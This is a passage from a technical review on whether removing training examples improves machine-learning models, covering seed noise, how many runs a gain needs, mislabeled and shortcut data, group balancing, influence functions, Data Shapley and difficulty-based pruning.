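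In *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Hyland and Tople (2019) found the same imbalance in the models' weights. They trained logistic regressions and networks with one hidden layer on four two-class data sets, with between 9,000 and 379,000 training examples, and measured the distance between the final weights of pairs of models. Changing the seed almost always moved the weights more than changing one example did. For the networks, the spreads they report imply that the distance between models trained with different seeds is typically three to five times the largest distance caused by changing any one example they tried. For logistic regression, it is at least 14 times. In a few cases, changing one example moved a network's weights about as much as changing the seed, and Hyland and Tople suspect that those examples came up near the start of training.

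### Luck on one test set

Two networks can have very different weights and the same accuracy, so the distance between their weights does not show how much the random seed affects performance. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, measured the seed's effect on accuracy by training a small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times at each of several training lengths, changing only the seed. After 64 epochs, accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points between runs. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

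Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The run with the highest score on the first half was no better than average on the second. The runs that scored in the top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points.

The reason is that the runs disagree about borderline images, and their errors on different images are almost independent. An image that 60% of runs get right behaves like a biased coin, and a run's accuracy is the average of 10,000 such coin flips. If a share εᵢ of runs gets image i wrong, independent errors give the accuracy a variance of

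(1/n²) × the sum of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) over the n test images.

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, nearly all of the observed 0.149. Only the small remainder reflects differences in model quality. Jordan estimates that accuracy on the underlying distribution, the unlimited supply of images from which the test set came, varies by 0.033 points between runs.

With two classes, the variance in error rate between training runs can be estimated as the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test cases. This holds if the runs' votes are well calibrated, so that about 30% of the images that 30% of runs call "cat" are cats. If a classifier is wrong on 4% of 1,000 test cases, the standard deviation is about √(0.04/2,000), or 0.45 percentage points, almost all of it due to chance. With 10,000 test cases, it is about 0.14 points.

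In some settings, the seed does produce better and worse models. After only 4 epochs, the standard deviation was 0.52 points on the underlying distribution, close to the 0.56 on the test set. When Jordan fine-tuned BERT-Large, a language model from 2018, on a small task, the standard deviations were 2.08 points on the underlying distribution and 2.24 on the test set. Real differences also grow when the test data are unlike the training data. For networks trained on ImageNet, the underlying standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Even when a lucky seed produces a better model, the improvement is not evidence that removing data helped.

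### From one example to half the data

Removing more examples has a larger effect, but the effect of even a large removal can be smaller than the variation due to chance. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, trained image networks on 300 random halves of the CIFAR-10 training set (25,000 images each), with 40 random seeds for each half. For each test image, they measured how much of the variance in the model's output came from the choice of half and how much came from the seed. For the median test image, the seed accounted for 3.43 times as much variance as the choice of half.

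The same ratio was 0.19 for BERT on a task about questions and answers, and 0.39 for GPT-2, an early language model, on Wikipedia text. Both language models started from fixed pretrained weights, while the image networks started from scratch, which probably explains much of the difference between the two groups.

These figures also give a rough estimate of the effect of one image, assuming that the effects of single images add up, which is only approximately true. Let τ be the typical effect. A random half includes each of the 50,000 images with probability one half, so the choice of half contributes a variance of 50,000 × τ²/4. If the seed variance is 3.43 times that, τ is about 1/200 of the standard deviation between seeds.

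Noise on this scale also distorts tests of methods that predict the effect of removal without retraining, such as influence functions. With R seeds per subset and a noise ratio of λ, the correlation between predicted and measured effects shrinks by a factor of √(1 + λ/R). With λ = 3.43 and the usual five seeds, even a perfect method would have a correlation of only 0.77. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two seeds per subset and correct for it. This reproduces the five-seed result with the same accuracy and two to five times fewer training runs.

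The 2,550 GPT-2 runs in *LoRIF* show that single examples can have measurable effects when the runs are paired and numerous. Across 487 test passages, the measured effects, averaged over seeds, had a mean rank correlation of 0.40 with the predicted effects. If the measurements had been pure noise, the correlation would have been close to zero. The training set had only 1,024 passages, so each example had more influence than it would in a large corpus.

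A second *LoRIF* experiment used a full training set of 232,585 passages. For each of ten test passages, the experimenters removed the group of training passages that their method scored as most helpful or most harmful to it, then retrained with three paired seeds. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better.

| Passages removed | Most helpful removed: change in perplexity | Most harmful removed: change in perplexity |
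|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 1% | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 10% | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 25% | +13.11 | −4.25 |

Both columns involve the same number of training steps, so the gap between them comes from which passages were missing. The fall in perplexity in the last column is harder to interpret, because the runs had a fixed number of epochs, so removing passages also shortened training, and there was no control with random removals. Each fall also applies only to the test passage for which the experimenters chose the removals, and the same removals may make the model worse on other text.

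### Removals that change the spread

Removing a training example can change how much a model's predictions vary between training runs, as well as their average. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models and measure how removal changes that distribution. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. They also found MNIST images whose removal changed the variance a lot and the average very little, and confirmed this by retraining.

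The spread between runs matters when an experimenter reports the best of several. The best of five runs is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation is 0.45 points, that is a gain of 0.52 points. If removing data doubles the standard deviation, the gain rises to 1.05 points. A removal that only makes training less stable can therefore look like an improvement.

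Training on less data can itself make scores vary more between runs. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), four runs on the full training set all scored between 86.8% and 86.9%. The standard deviation was 0.73 points with half the data and 1.59 with a fifth of it, although the last figure comes from only two seeds. Measuring the noise only on the full set may therefore underestimate the noise in the pruned runs.

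### How many runs a small gain needs

Suppose accuracy varies by 0.45 points between runs and a removal truly raises it by 0.2 points. If each arm of the experiment (with the removed data and without) has n runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.45 × √(2/n). For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% level, the gain must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

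n = 2 × (2.80 × 0.45 / 0.2)² ≈ 80 runs per arm.

The number of runs grows with the inverse square of the gain.

| True gain (points) | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 13 |
| 0.2 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 318 |

When the number of runs is very small, the formula gives slightly too few, because the standard deviation is uncertain. A typical CIFAR-10 training image changes the output for one test image by about 1/200 of a standard deviation, for which the formula gives more than 600,000 runs per arm.

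A standard deviation of 0.45 points is realistic. In *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026), a study of pruning the training data of DNA models, most standard deviations between fine-tuning runs were 0.3 to 0.6 points. With three runs per arm, as in that study, a gain must be at least 1 point to have an 80% chance of being detected. Pruning raised one model's score on one benchmark from 66.46 to 66.98, but the standard error of this difference is about 0.38, so the gain could easily be chance. The same model's score fell by 0.43 points on a second benchmark, and the other models' scores fell by 0.6 to 1.3 points.

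### Paired seeds

Pairing can make the experiment much cheaper. The experimenter runs both arms with the same seed, takes the difference, and repeats this with other seeds. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, gives the number of pairs as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²,

where δ is the true gain and V is the variance of the difference within a pair. If the two runs in a pair have correlation r, V is 2 × 0.45² × (1 − r). A gain of 0.2 points then takes 80 pairs if r is 0, 40 if r is 0.5 and 8 if r is 0.9.

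In some training setups, a shared seed does not keep the runs correlated. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit of the starting weights can make two runs disagree as much as a new seed would, although this depends on how long training lasts. In such cases, pairing runs by seed helps little.

Image generators were more stable in *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026). Hardware rounding still made runs with identical seeds differ slightly, and their weights ended up 5–6% apart. But the standard deviation of their quality score was only 0.047, compared with 0.44 for runs with different seeds. Removing an example disturbs training more than rounding does, and it shifts every later batch unless the experimenter leaves a gap in its place, as in *LoRIF*. A few pilot pairs are enough for a rough idea of whether pairing reduces the variance.

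### Which random choices to repeat

The seeds must cover every random step that could affect the comparison. Dufour and colleagues trained 25 image generators with different seeds and scored ten sets of images from each. Retraining moved the score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from the same model, so an error bar based on new images alone is much too small. They advise treating differences below about 1.3% as inconclusive. Larger models and longer training barely reduced the relative spread. The error bars in the DNA study are similarly limited because they come from repeatedly fine-tuning one pretrained model per arm. The study measures variation between pretraining runs separately.

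A random control adds another source of variation, the choice of which examples to remove. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports results for language models trained on random selections of web text. At the larger of two scales, the standard deviation was 0.45 points between selections and 0.09 between training seeds. At the smaller scale, it was 0.26 between selections and 0.41 between seeds. These figures are rough because they come from three runs, but they suggest drawing a new random subset for each control run instead of retraining on one subset many times.

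### The luckiest of many removals

The calculations so far assume that the experimenter decided in advance which examples to remove. In practice, people often try many removals and report the best one. Suppose none of the removals has any effect and each gets one run. The scores are then random draws from a single distribution, and the highest of 20 draws is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.45 points, the best of 20 removals would score an average of 0.84 points above the mean by chance alone.

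| Useless removals tried | Apparent gain of the best (points) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 |

The best run loses most of its advantage on new data if the spread between runs is mostly luck on the test set. With the standard deviation of 0.149 points from Jordan's long runs, the best of 20 runs would look 0.28 points better than the average run, but only about 0.01 points of that gain would remain on new data.

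Significance tests have the same problem. If each of 20 useless removals has a 5% chance of passing by accident, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, so that each removal needs a p-value below 0.0025. Detecting a gain of 0.2 points then takes about 150 runs per arm for each removal, instead of 80.

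Using the 20 results only to choose a candidate usually takes less compute. The experimenter then tests that candidate alone, with fresh seeds in both arms and a second test set that played no part in the choice. Because this is a single planned comparison, 80 runs per arm are again enough.

The second test set is necessary even with fresh seeds. Suppose a removal raises the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points on half of all images and lowers it by 10 points on the other half, so the true gain is zero. On a test set of 1,000 images, these changes don't cancel exactly, and their average has a standard deviation of 10/√1,000, or 0.32 points. Retraining with more seeds gives a more precise estimate of this average but doesn't bring it closer to zero. If the experimenter chose the removal because it did well on those 1,000 images, the average is probably positive.

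### Which published gains could be chance

Gains of a few tenths of a point from one to three runs per arm, like the 0.52-point gain in the DNA study, are doubtful, especially if the researchers tried several scores or cutoffs first. The changes that Li and colleagues found on clean data are also too small to count as a benefit. A claim that one ordinary example harmed a deep network needs far more evidence than a single retraining.

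Seed noise matters much less in the street-image experiment by Kolossov and colleagues, because their final model was a logistic regression on fixed features. Such a model has a single best set of weights, and when Jordan repeatedly trained a regularized linear model on CIFAR-10, its accuracy varied by less than 0.01 points. The random choice of images to keep and the finite test set still add some noise.

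Some gains are far too large for chance, such as the average of 11.5 points that Li and colleagues gained on data with wrong labels. In *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026) corrupted some of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in a similar data set with 100 classes, then kept a quarter of each. Their best pruning rule beat a random quarter by 3.8 to 11.3 points, which doesn't show that it would beat the full data set. A bad choice of examples can have an even larger effect. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, a random quarter gave 81.8% accuracy, while the quarter with the largest errors early in training, which contained many of the wrong labels, gave 27.5%.

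## Removing examples that mislead the model

Most of the gains in the previous section that were too large to be due to chance came from data with wrong labels. Examples with correct labels can also mislead a model, for instance when they all have the same background or when one group far outnumbers another. Removing examples based on a score that finds wrong labels may miss these other kinds of harm or even make them worse.

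### Wrong labels

Wrong labels do the most damage when they follow a pattern, because a model can learn the pattern, whereas random errors partly cancel out. Consistent errors are common in weak supervision, where experts write simple rules to label text automatically. One rule might label every review containing "good" as positive, and another every review containing "bad" as negative. A "label model" settles conflicts between the rules, for example by majority vote, and engineers then train a classifier on the resulting labels.

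Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022), in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, discarded the examples with the least reliable labels before training the classifier. They used a pretrained language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, found each text's 20 nearest neighbors, and measured how often the neighbors' labels differed from the text's own. A review labeled "positive" is probably mislabeled if most of its neighbors are labeled "negative". They kept the examples whose labels best matched their neighbors' and used hand-labeled validation data to choose what share to keep, from 10% to 100%.

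The tests covered seven text data sets, five label models and two classifiers, for a total of 70 combinations. Selection raised the average accuracy in 61 of them, and the mean gain over all 70 was 3.65 points. The largest gain was 19 points, from 71.97% to 91.07%, on a task about how two things named in a sentence are related. That is far more than the spread between runs, which was below 2 points. On news articles, no gain exceeded 1.7 points. Using only 100 hand-labeled examples to choose the share of data to keep gave broadly similar gains. With no validation data, keeping 60% worked best, with a median gain of 1.7 points.

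Discarding labels pays off only if the remaining ones are accurate enough to make up for the smaller number. Lang and colleagues prove a bound on the extra error for two classes, which is proportional to

1 / ((1 − α − γ) √n),

where n is the number of examples, α is the share of "positive" labels that are wrong and γ is the share of "negative" labels that are wrong. Suppose α and γ are both 20%. Dropping half the examples multiplies the bound by 1.41 through n. If the wrong labels fall to 5%, the bound still ends up 6% lower, but if they fall only to 10%, it ends up 6% higher. The bound assumes that errors are random within each class, so it leaves out the patterned errors that a classifier can learn.

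A correctly labeled example can also reduce performance if the model is too simple to handle it. In *Are all training examples equally valuable?*, Lapedriza, Bylinskii and colleagues (2013) trained detectors for 20 kinds of object, adding the training examples in order of usefulness. With a simple linear classifier, training on a subset beat training on the full set for every kind of object, and the best subset was always less than half of the data. With a stronger classifier, this happened for 16 kinds, and the best subset was always more than half. The least useful examples tended to show objects that were cut off or partly hidden, which these detectors could not handle. The gains are somewhat overstated because the best subsets were picked by their test performance, but the comparison suggests that such examples do less damage to stronger models.

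### Shortcuts

A shortcut, or spurious feature, predicts the label in the training set but not elsewhere. *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025) gives the example of cows photographed on grass. A model trained on such photographs may learn that a green background means "cow" and fail when the background changes.

The usual test is Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 training images in which most water birds appear on water and most land birds on land. The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. Researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups, because a model that uses only the background can still have high average accuracy.

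Networks tend to learn simple features first, and a background is simpler than a bird. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove for a simplified network that the shortcut dominates early training when

s(2α − 1) > c,

where s is the strength of the shortcut, c is the strength of the real feature and α is now the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. If α is 95%, the shortcut wins when it is more than 1.11 times as strong as the real feature. At 75% it must be more than twice as strong, and at 50% it cannot win. Removing examples in which the shortcut holds lowers α, which makes the real feature more likely to win.

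More training does not necessarily solve the problem. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves, for a small artificial task, that an easier shortcut delays the learning of the real feature. In its experiments, the network also kept the shortcut after learning the real feature.

Shortcuts also distort the difficulty scores that many pruning methods use. A land bird on water has a high loss early in training because of its background, even if the bird itself looks typical. Removing "hard" examples therefore deletes the images that could have corrected the model. *DROP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) studied this risk systematically and found that existing pruning methods can produce highly biased classifiers.

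Some examples with the shortcut do more harm than others. Mulchandani and Kim found that a small number of examples can make a model rely on a shortcut if the shortcut in them is simple and the real feature is difficult. A cow in plain view on grass can teach the model about cows, but if the cow is barely recognizable, relying on the grass is the only easy way to lower the loss. Pruning such examples matched or beat the best earlier results on the standard tests they used, where the shortcut is easy to identify. In some of those tests, 97% of a class has the shortcut.

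Fazla and Hashemi score the two difficulties separately. They first train a model that gives extra weight to the examples it already gets right, so that it learns mainly the shortcut. They then train a second model whose outputs are added to the first one's, so that it learns what the shortcut does not explain. Each example's total loss over training gives one score for the background and another for the bird. A standard model trained on a 10% subset of Waterbirds chosen with these scores had a worst-group accuracy 11.33 points higher than one trained on the full set. The method doesn't require group labels for the images, but it doesn't save computing, because both scoring models train on all the data.

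### Over-represented groups

If the groups are known, a simpler method is to discard random examples from the large groups until all groups are the same size. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains why this can help even when nothing is wrong with the discarded examples.

When a linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, long training with the usual loss brings it close to the maximum-margin boundary, which lies midway between each class's nearest points to the other. A larger class usually has points that reach further toward the other class, and these push the boundary toward the smaller class.

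For example, suppose two classes lie on a line, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. The first has 10,000 training points centered at −4, and the second has 100 centered at +4. The highest of the 10,000 is typically at about −0.15 and the lowest of the 100 at about 1.49, so the boundary midway between them falls at about 0.67. That boundary misclassifies about 14 times as many members of the small class as a boundary at zero would. Cutting the large class to 100 random points lowers its highest point to about −1.49 and moves the boundary, on average, to zero.

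The gain from discarding data depends on the tails of the distribution. If both classes had hard limits, as in a uniform distribution, a sample of 100 points would nearly reach the limit and a sample of 10,000 could not go past it, so discarding data would not help. When the imbalance is between groups within each class, the extreme points tilt the boundary toward the shortcut instead of shifting it.

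Chaudhuri and colleagues tested balancing on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of 162,770 portraits. The task in CelebA is to recognize blond hair, and few of the portraits show blond men.

| Data set | Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | All data | 89% | 63% |
| Waterbirds | Balanced groups | 93% | 88% |
| CelebA | All data | 95% | 36% |
| CelebA | Balanced groups | 91% | 83% |

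On CelebA, the worst group gained 47 points while the average fell by 4, so whether removal improved the model depends on the measure. The balanced runs first trained the network on all the data and then retrained only its last layer on the balanced subset, so the removed examples were still used in training.

### Source data that clash with the target task

In transfer learning, engineers train a model on a large source data set and then adapt it to a smaller target task. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, looked for classes of ImageNet photographs that harm this second step. They trained 7,540 models, each without a random selection of classes, and adapted them to the target task. Removing one class at a time would have revealed little, because ImageNet has more than 100 breeds of dog and the others make up for a missing one. A class's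 influence on a target image is the average probability that models trained with the class give the correct answer, minus the average for models trained without it.

They then removed the classes with the most negative influence and retrained. The table gives the accuracy on five of the eleven target tasks, averaged over ten runs.

| Target task | All of ImageNet | Harmful classes removed | Hand-picked relevant classes only |
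|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 83.41% | 87.59% | 87.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.16% | 83.64% | 75.53% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.37% | 61.46% | 55.21% |
| Cars | 39.55% | 40.59% | 21.71% |
| Flowers | 82.92% | 82.89% | – |

The gains on Pets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are many times their standard errors. The six tasks not shown gained between 0.27 and 1.19 points, and the smallest of these gains could be chance, especially since each figure is the best result from trying several numbers of removed classes. Keeping only the classes that looked relevant usually did worse than using all of ImageNet, so the harmful classes are hard to identify by intuition.

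For CIFAR-10, the harmful classes included bookshops and jigsaw puzzles. Jain and colleagues could trace some errors to a specific class. For example, the model often mistook one picture of a dog for a horse, and did so less often after they removed the "sorrel horse" class. Single images could also be harmful. An ImageNet picture of a flying lawnmower made the model worse at recognizing an airplane of similar shape. That picture may be harmless for ImageNet's own task, so whether an example is harmful depends on the target task.

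### Influence functions

Training thousands of models is rarely practical. An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from a single trained model. At the end of training, the pulls of all the examples on the weights balance. Dropping one example removes its pull, and the weights settle in a slightly different place. For a model with one weight, the estimated change in test loss is

(slope of the test loss × slope of the dropped example's loss) / curvature of the total training loss.

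With more weights, gradients replace the slopes, and the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, replaces the division by curvature.

In the three-point example from the first section, the fitted line y = wx has slope 0.357 and the test point is (4,4). The total squared error has curvature 2 × 14 = 28. At the fitted slope, the derivative of the loss on (3,0) is 6.43 and the derivative of the test loss is −20.57. The estimated effect of dropping (3,0) on the test loss is −20.57 × 6.43 / 28 = −4.72, while the true effect is −6.61. The estimate has the right sign but is too small, because one point out of three is a large part of the data. The approximation improves when each example has only a small effect.

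Influence functions face further difficulties in deep networks. Training often stops before the examples' gradients cancel out, and the Hessian is too large to invert exactly. Removing one example also changes the model far less than changing the random seed does. Influence functions are therefore more useful for ranking groups of suspicious examples than for showing that a single example is harmful.

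### Data Shapley

The leave-one-out effect also undervalues examples that can replace each other. Data Shapley instead averages an example's contribution over training sets of every size. It applies a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. Let U(S) be the utility, or performance, of a model trained on subset S. Place the examples in a random order and add them one at a time. Then

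Shapley value of example i = average over all orders of [U(P with i) − U(P)],

where P is the set of examples that come before i. The values add up to the utility of the full set minus that of the empty set, and interchangeable examples get equal values.

For the three points, let the utility U be 16 minus the squared error at (4,4), since an untrained line with slope 0 has a squared error of 16 there. Three points have six possible orders. The wrong point (3,0) comes first in two of them and contributes nothing, because the slope stays at 0. When it comes second, it lowers U by 12.96 after (1,1) and by 7.67 after (2,2). When it comes last, in the remaining two orders, it lowers U by 6.61 each time. Its value is the average over the six orders, −33.85 / 6 = −5.64. The table compares the three measures, and a negative number in any column means the point is harmful.

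| Point | Leave-one-out effect | Influence estimate | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,0) | −6.61 | −4.72 | −5.64 |
| (1,1) | +1.06 | +0.94 | +6.19 |
| (2,2) | +6.35 | +3.78 | +8.84 |

The Shapley value of (1,1) is much higher than its leave-one-out effect because that point alone gives the correct slope. If (3,0) were absent, (1,1) and (2,2) would each have a leave-one-out effect of zero but a Shapley value of 8.

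The exact calculation requires training a model for every subset of the examples. Three examples have eight subsets, but 50 have more than a quadrillion, so researchers estimate the values from a sample of random orderings of the examples.

### Whether Shapley values select good subsets

The usual way to use these values is to keep the highest-scoring examples. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the resulting subset can be no better than a random one. Suppose a model must handle three kinds of data and three clients offer training sets. In one case, each client has a different kind. In another, clients 1 and 2 both have the first two kinds and client 3 has the third. Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases. In the first case, any two clients cover two thirds of the task. In the second, clients 1 and 3 cover all of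 it, while clients 1 and 2 cover only two thirds, a difference that the values do not reflect.

They prove more generally that, without assumptions about the utility, no rule that uses only Shapley values can reliably beat guessing when it compares two subsets. In their experiments with clean data, the highest-scoring subsets were only slightly better than random ones, and sometimes worse.

The same study shows that Shapley values rank all the clean examples above all the bad ones if replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers performance. In experiments with many flipped labels, selection by Shapley value matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets. The method is therefore better suited to finding wrong labels than to choosing among good examples.

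Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, also object that the general proof covers every possible utility, including ones no real training procedure would produce. Their method, NASH, calculates a separate Shapley value for each validation example and gives less credit each time the selected data helps with the same example again. In the second case with the three clients, clients 1 and 2 together score (1, 1, 0) on the three kinds of data, and clients 1 and 3 score (½, ½, 1). Both scores sum to 2, but diminishing credit correctly ranks the second pair higher.

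NASH beat random selection and ordinary Shapley selection at every subset size in the main experiments, which included fine-tuning a language model with 7 billion weights. These comparisons answer the objection about chance, but they don't show whether a subset beats the full set.

### In-Run Data Shapley

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining by calculating a Shapley value for each training step and adding up the results. A small step changes the validation loss by an amount that is nearly a sum of separate contributions from the examples in the batch. If a fall in the loss counts as positive, an example's contribution in one step is approximately

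step size × (gradient of the validation loss · gradient of the example's loss).

The dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is positive when the example moves the weights in a direction that lowers the validation loss. A more accurate version adds a term for interactions between examples in the batch, so that near-copies split the credit. The simple version hardly slows training, while the more accurate one roughly doubles training time.

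They trained GPT-2 small on a random subset of about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a large and already curated collection of text, and used the method to calculate each text's value for the Pile's validation set. About 16% of the texts had negative values. A new model trained without those texts reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer iterations. Using influence functions to choose which texts to remove also sped up training, but slightly less.

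This is evidence that the model reaches one validation target sooner. Removing the same amount of text at random should hardly change the early part of the loss curve, so the choice of texts probably explains the speedup. But the target, a loss of 3.75 (a perplexity of about 43), is an intermediate point for a small model, and reaching it sooner does not show that the final model would be better. The speedup also leaves out the first training run, which was needed to calculate the values.

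Many of the texts with negative values were visibly of low quality, but others may have had negative values only because they differed from the validation set. Values also change during training. When the validation text was about mathematics, general web pages helped in the first few iterations, then became harmful, and finally had almost no effect. Removing every text with a negative total could therefore delete material that is useful for another task or early in training.

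The original formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most large models train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step using past gradients. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.06) between the same examples' values under the two optimizers. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because estimates for single examples also vary between runs of the same optimizer. The paper's corrected formula uses Adam's actual step in place of the example's gradient. Its predictions correlated above 0.99 with the measured effects of single steps, and calculating them slowed training by 5%.

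They also tested pruning on 5,000 sentences from film reviews, with three seeds. Removing the lowest-valued 10% gave 88.8% accuracy, against 87.0% for a random 10% and 85.6% for the highest-valued 10%. When they removed 20%, the advantage over random removal shrank to 0.35 points, or about three of the 872 test sentences. The results do not include a model trained on all 5,000 sentences, so they cannot show whether pruning improved accuracy over using the full set.

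### Removal, relabeling and down-weighting

Engineers can correct the labels of misleading examples or give those examples less weight before training, or try to erase their effect afterward. Replacing a wrong label with the correct one is better than removing the example. In the three-point example, changing (3,0) to (3,3) gives a slope of 1, the same as deleting the point. If the labels had some noise, the estimated slope would vary less with the corrected point than without it, because the sum of x² would be 14 instead of 5.

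Relabeling suspicious examples is difficult because it requires knowing the correct labels. In the two-cluster theory described earlier, about half of the discarded examples had correct labels. Flipping all their labels would have left about as many errors as before, whereas discarding the examples removed the errors. Lang and colleagues tried replacing each suspicious label with the majority label of its neighbors, but this mostly failed to improve the labels or the classifier. They suggest that the rules may be wrong about most of the examples near a class boundary, so the neighbors' labels would be wrong too. Relabeling works better when a person or a much stronger model can check the examples.

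Down-weighting a doubtful example keeps whatever information it contains. For models with few parameters and plenty of data, the earlier theory shows that ideal example weights are never worse than removal. This advantage can disappear in models that fit all their training data perfectly. The maximum-margin boundary depends only on the points closest to it, and reducing a point's weight doesn't change its position. With long enough training, down-weighting one of these points therefore has no effect, whereas deleting it moves the boundary.

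Example weights matter more if training stops early or penalizes large model parameters, so the benefit of reweighting depends on those settings. *Better than Balancing* criticizes loss-adjusting methods for this sensitivity, and instead removes the examples that contribute most to a shortcut. Chaudhuri and colleagues likewise report that more sophisticated methods for unequal groups have no clear advantage over discarding data. But balancing by removal can waste most of a data set when the smallest group is tiny. Chaudhuri's group reduced this waste by retraining only the last layer on balanced data, so the rest of the network still learned from every example.

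## Removing easy and low-information examples

Easy examples have correct labels and typical features, so they rarely mislead a model. But they may waste training time, because a model that already gives the right answer with near certainty has little to learn from them. Dropping them should save time without changing accuracy. Several well-known studies of image classifiers found roughly this, though some also reported slightly higher accuracy with fewer images. In reinforcement learning for language models, many prompts provide no learning signal, and there is stronger evidence that avoiding them helps.

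### Scores for difficulty

Researchers have to measure difficulty before they can remove the easiest examples. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) checked each image whenever it came up in a batch, and counted a forgetting event each time the model got an image wrong after getting it right on the previous check. They called an image "unforgettable" if the model learned it and never got it wrong again. Images the model never learned got an infinite count, which ranked them as the hardest.

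They also measured the margin, here the model's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any other class. Paul and colleagues introduced a score called EL2N, the average length of the model's error vector:

EL2N = average over networks of √(sum over classes of (p − y)²),

where p is the probability that the network gives to a class, and y is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the others. They averaged over ten networks, because scores from a single network selected worse subsets. The table shows both measures for one network and a picture labeled "cat".

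| Cat | Dog | Horse | Margin | EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.89 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | −2.89 | 1.31 |

EL2N scores are useful after a few epochs, while the ranking by forgetting events takes between 25 and 75 epochs to settle. On small data sets, the measures largely agree. Toneva and colleagues found that images with more forgetting events also had lower margins when the model misclassified them (a rank correlation of −0.74). On ImageNet, which examples count as easy depends more on the score. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, found large differences between the rankings that various scores produce, although a few pairs had correlations above 0.7.

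### The first results on CIFAR-10

Toneva and colleagues trained a network on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 with five seeds and found that 15,628 images, or 31.3%, were unforgettable in all five runs. They then removed the images with the fewest forgetting events first and retrained from scratch with the same settings. Accuracy stayed about the same with 30% of the images removed and fell by less than 0.2 points with 35% removed. It fell quickly when they removed the same number of images at random. In MNIST, a simpler dataset of digits, 91.7% of the images were unforgettable, and the network could do without 80% of them.

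In another experiment, they removed blocks of 5,000 images with progressively more forgetting events. Removing blocks with more forgetting events hurt the model more until near the end of the range, where the trend reversed. They suggest that some of the most forgotten images harm the model, possibly because they are mislabeled. When they randomly changed 20% of the labels, none of the mislabeled images was unforgettable. Removing easy images did no harm, but the only sign of a gain in these experiments came from removing very hard ones.

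Paul and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2021. They removed the half of CIFAR-10 with the lowest EL2N scores and reported "slightly improving test accuracy". Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the result as no loss of accuracy. Each average came from four runs, and if those runs varied as much as the ones Jordan measured on CIFAR-10, a gain would have to be about 0.3 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. A slight improvement could therefore easily be luck. On CIFAR-100, a harder data set, they removed a quarter of the images and accuracy fell by at most 1%.

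The paper now carries a correction, which does not affect the EL2N result. The first version also reported that another score, based on the size of each example's gradient, could identify important images before any training. In 2023, Kirsch traced this finding to a bug in a software library. In the corrected results, that score performs poorly before training but beats random selection later in training.

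Even Paul and colleagues found that keeping only the hardest images was not always best. When they trained on 40% of CIFAR-10, accuracy was highest if they also left out the roughly 500 images with the highest difficulty scores. With 10% of the labels scrambled, they had to leave out more for the best accuracy. When they trained on half of the images with clean labels, leaving out the hardest ones no longer helped.

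### Abundant and scarce data

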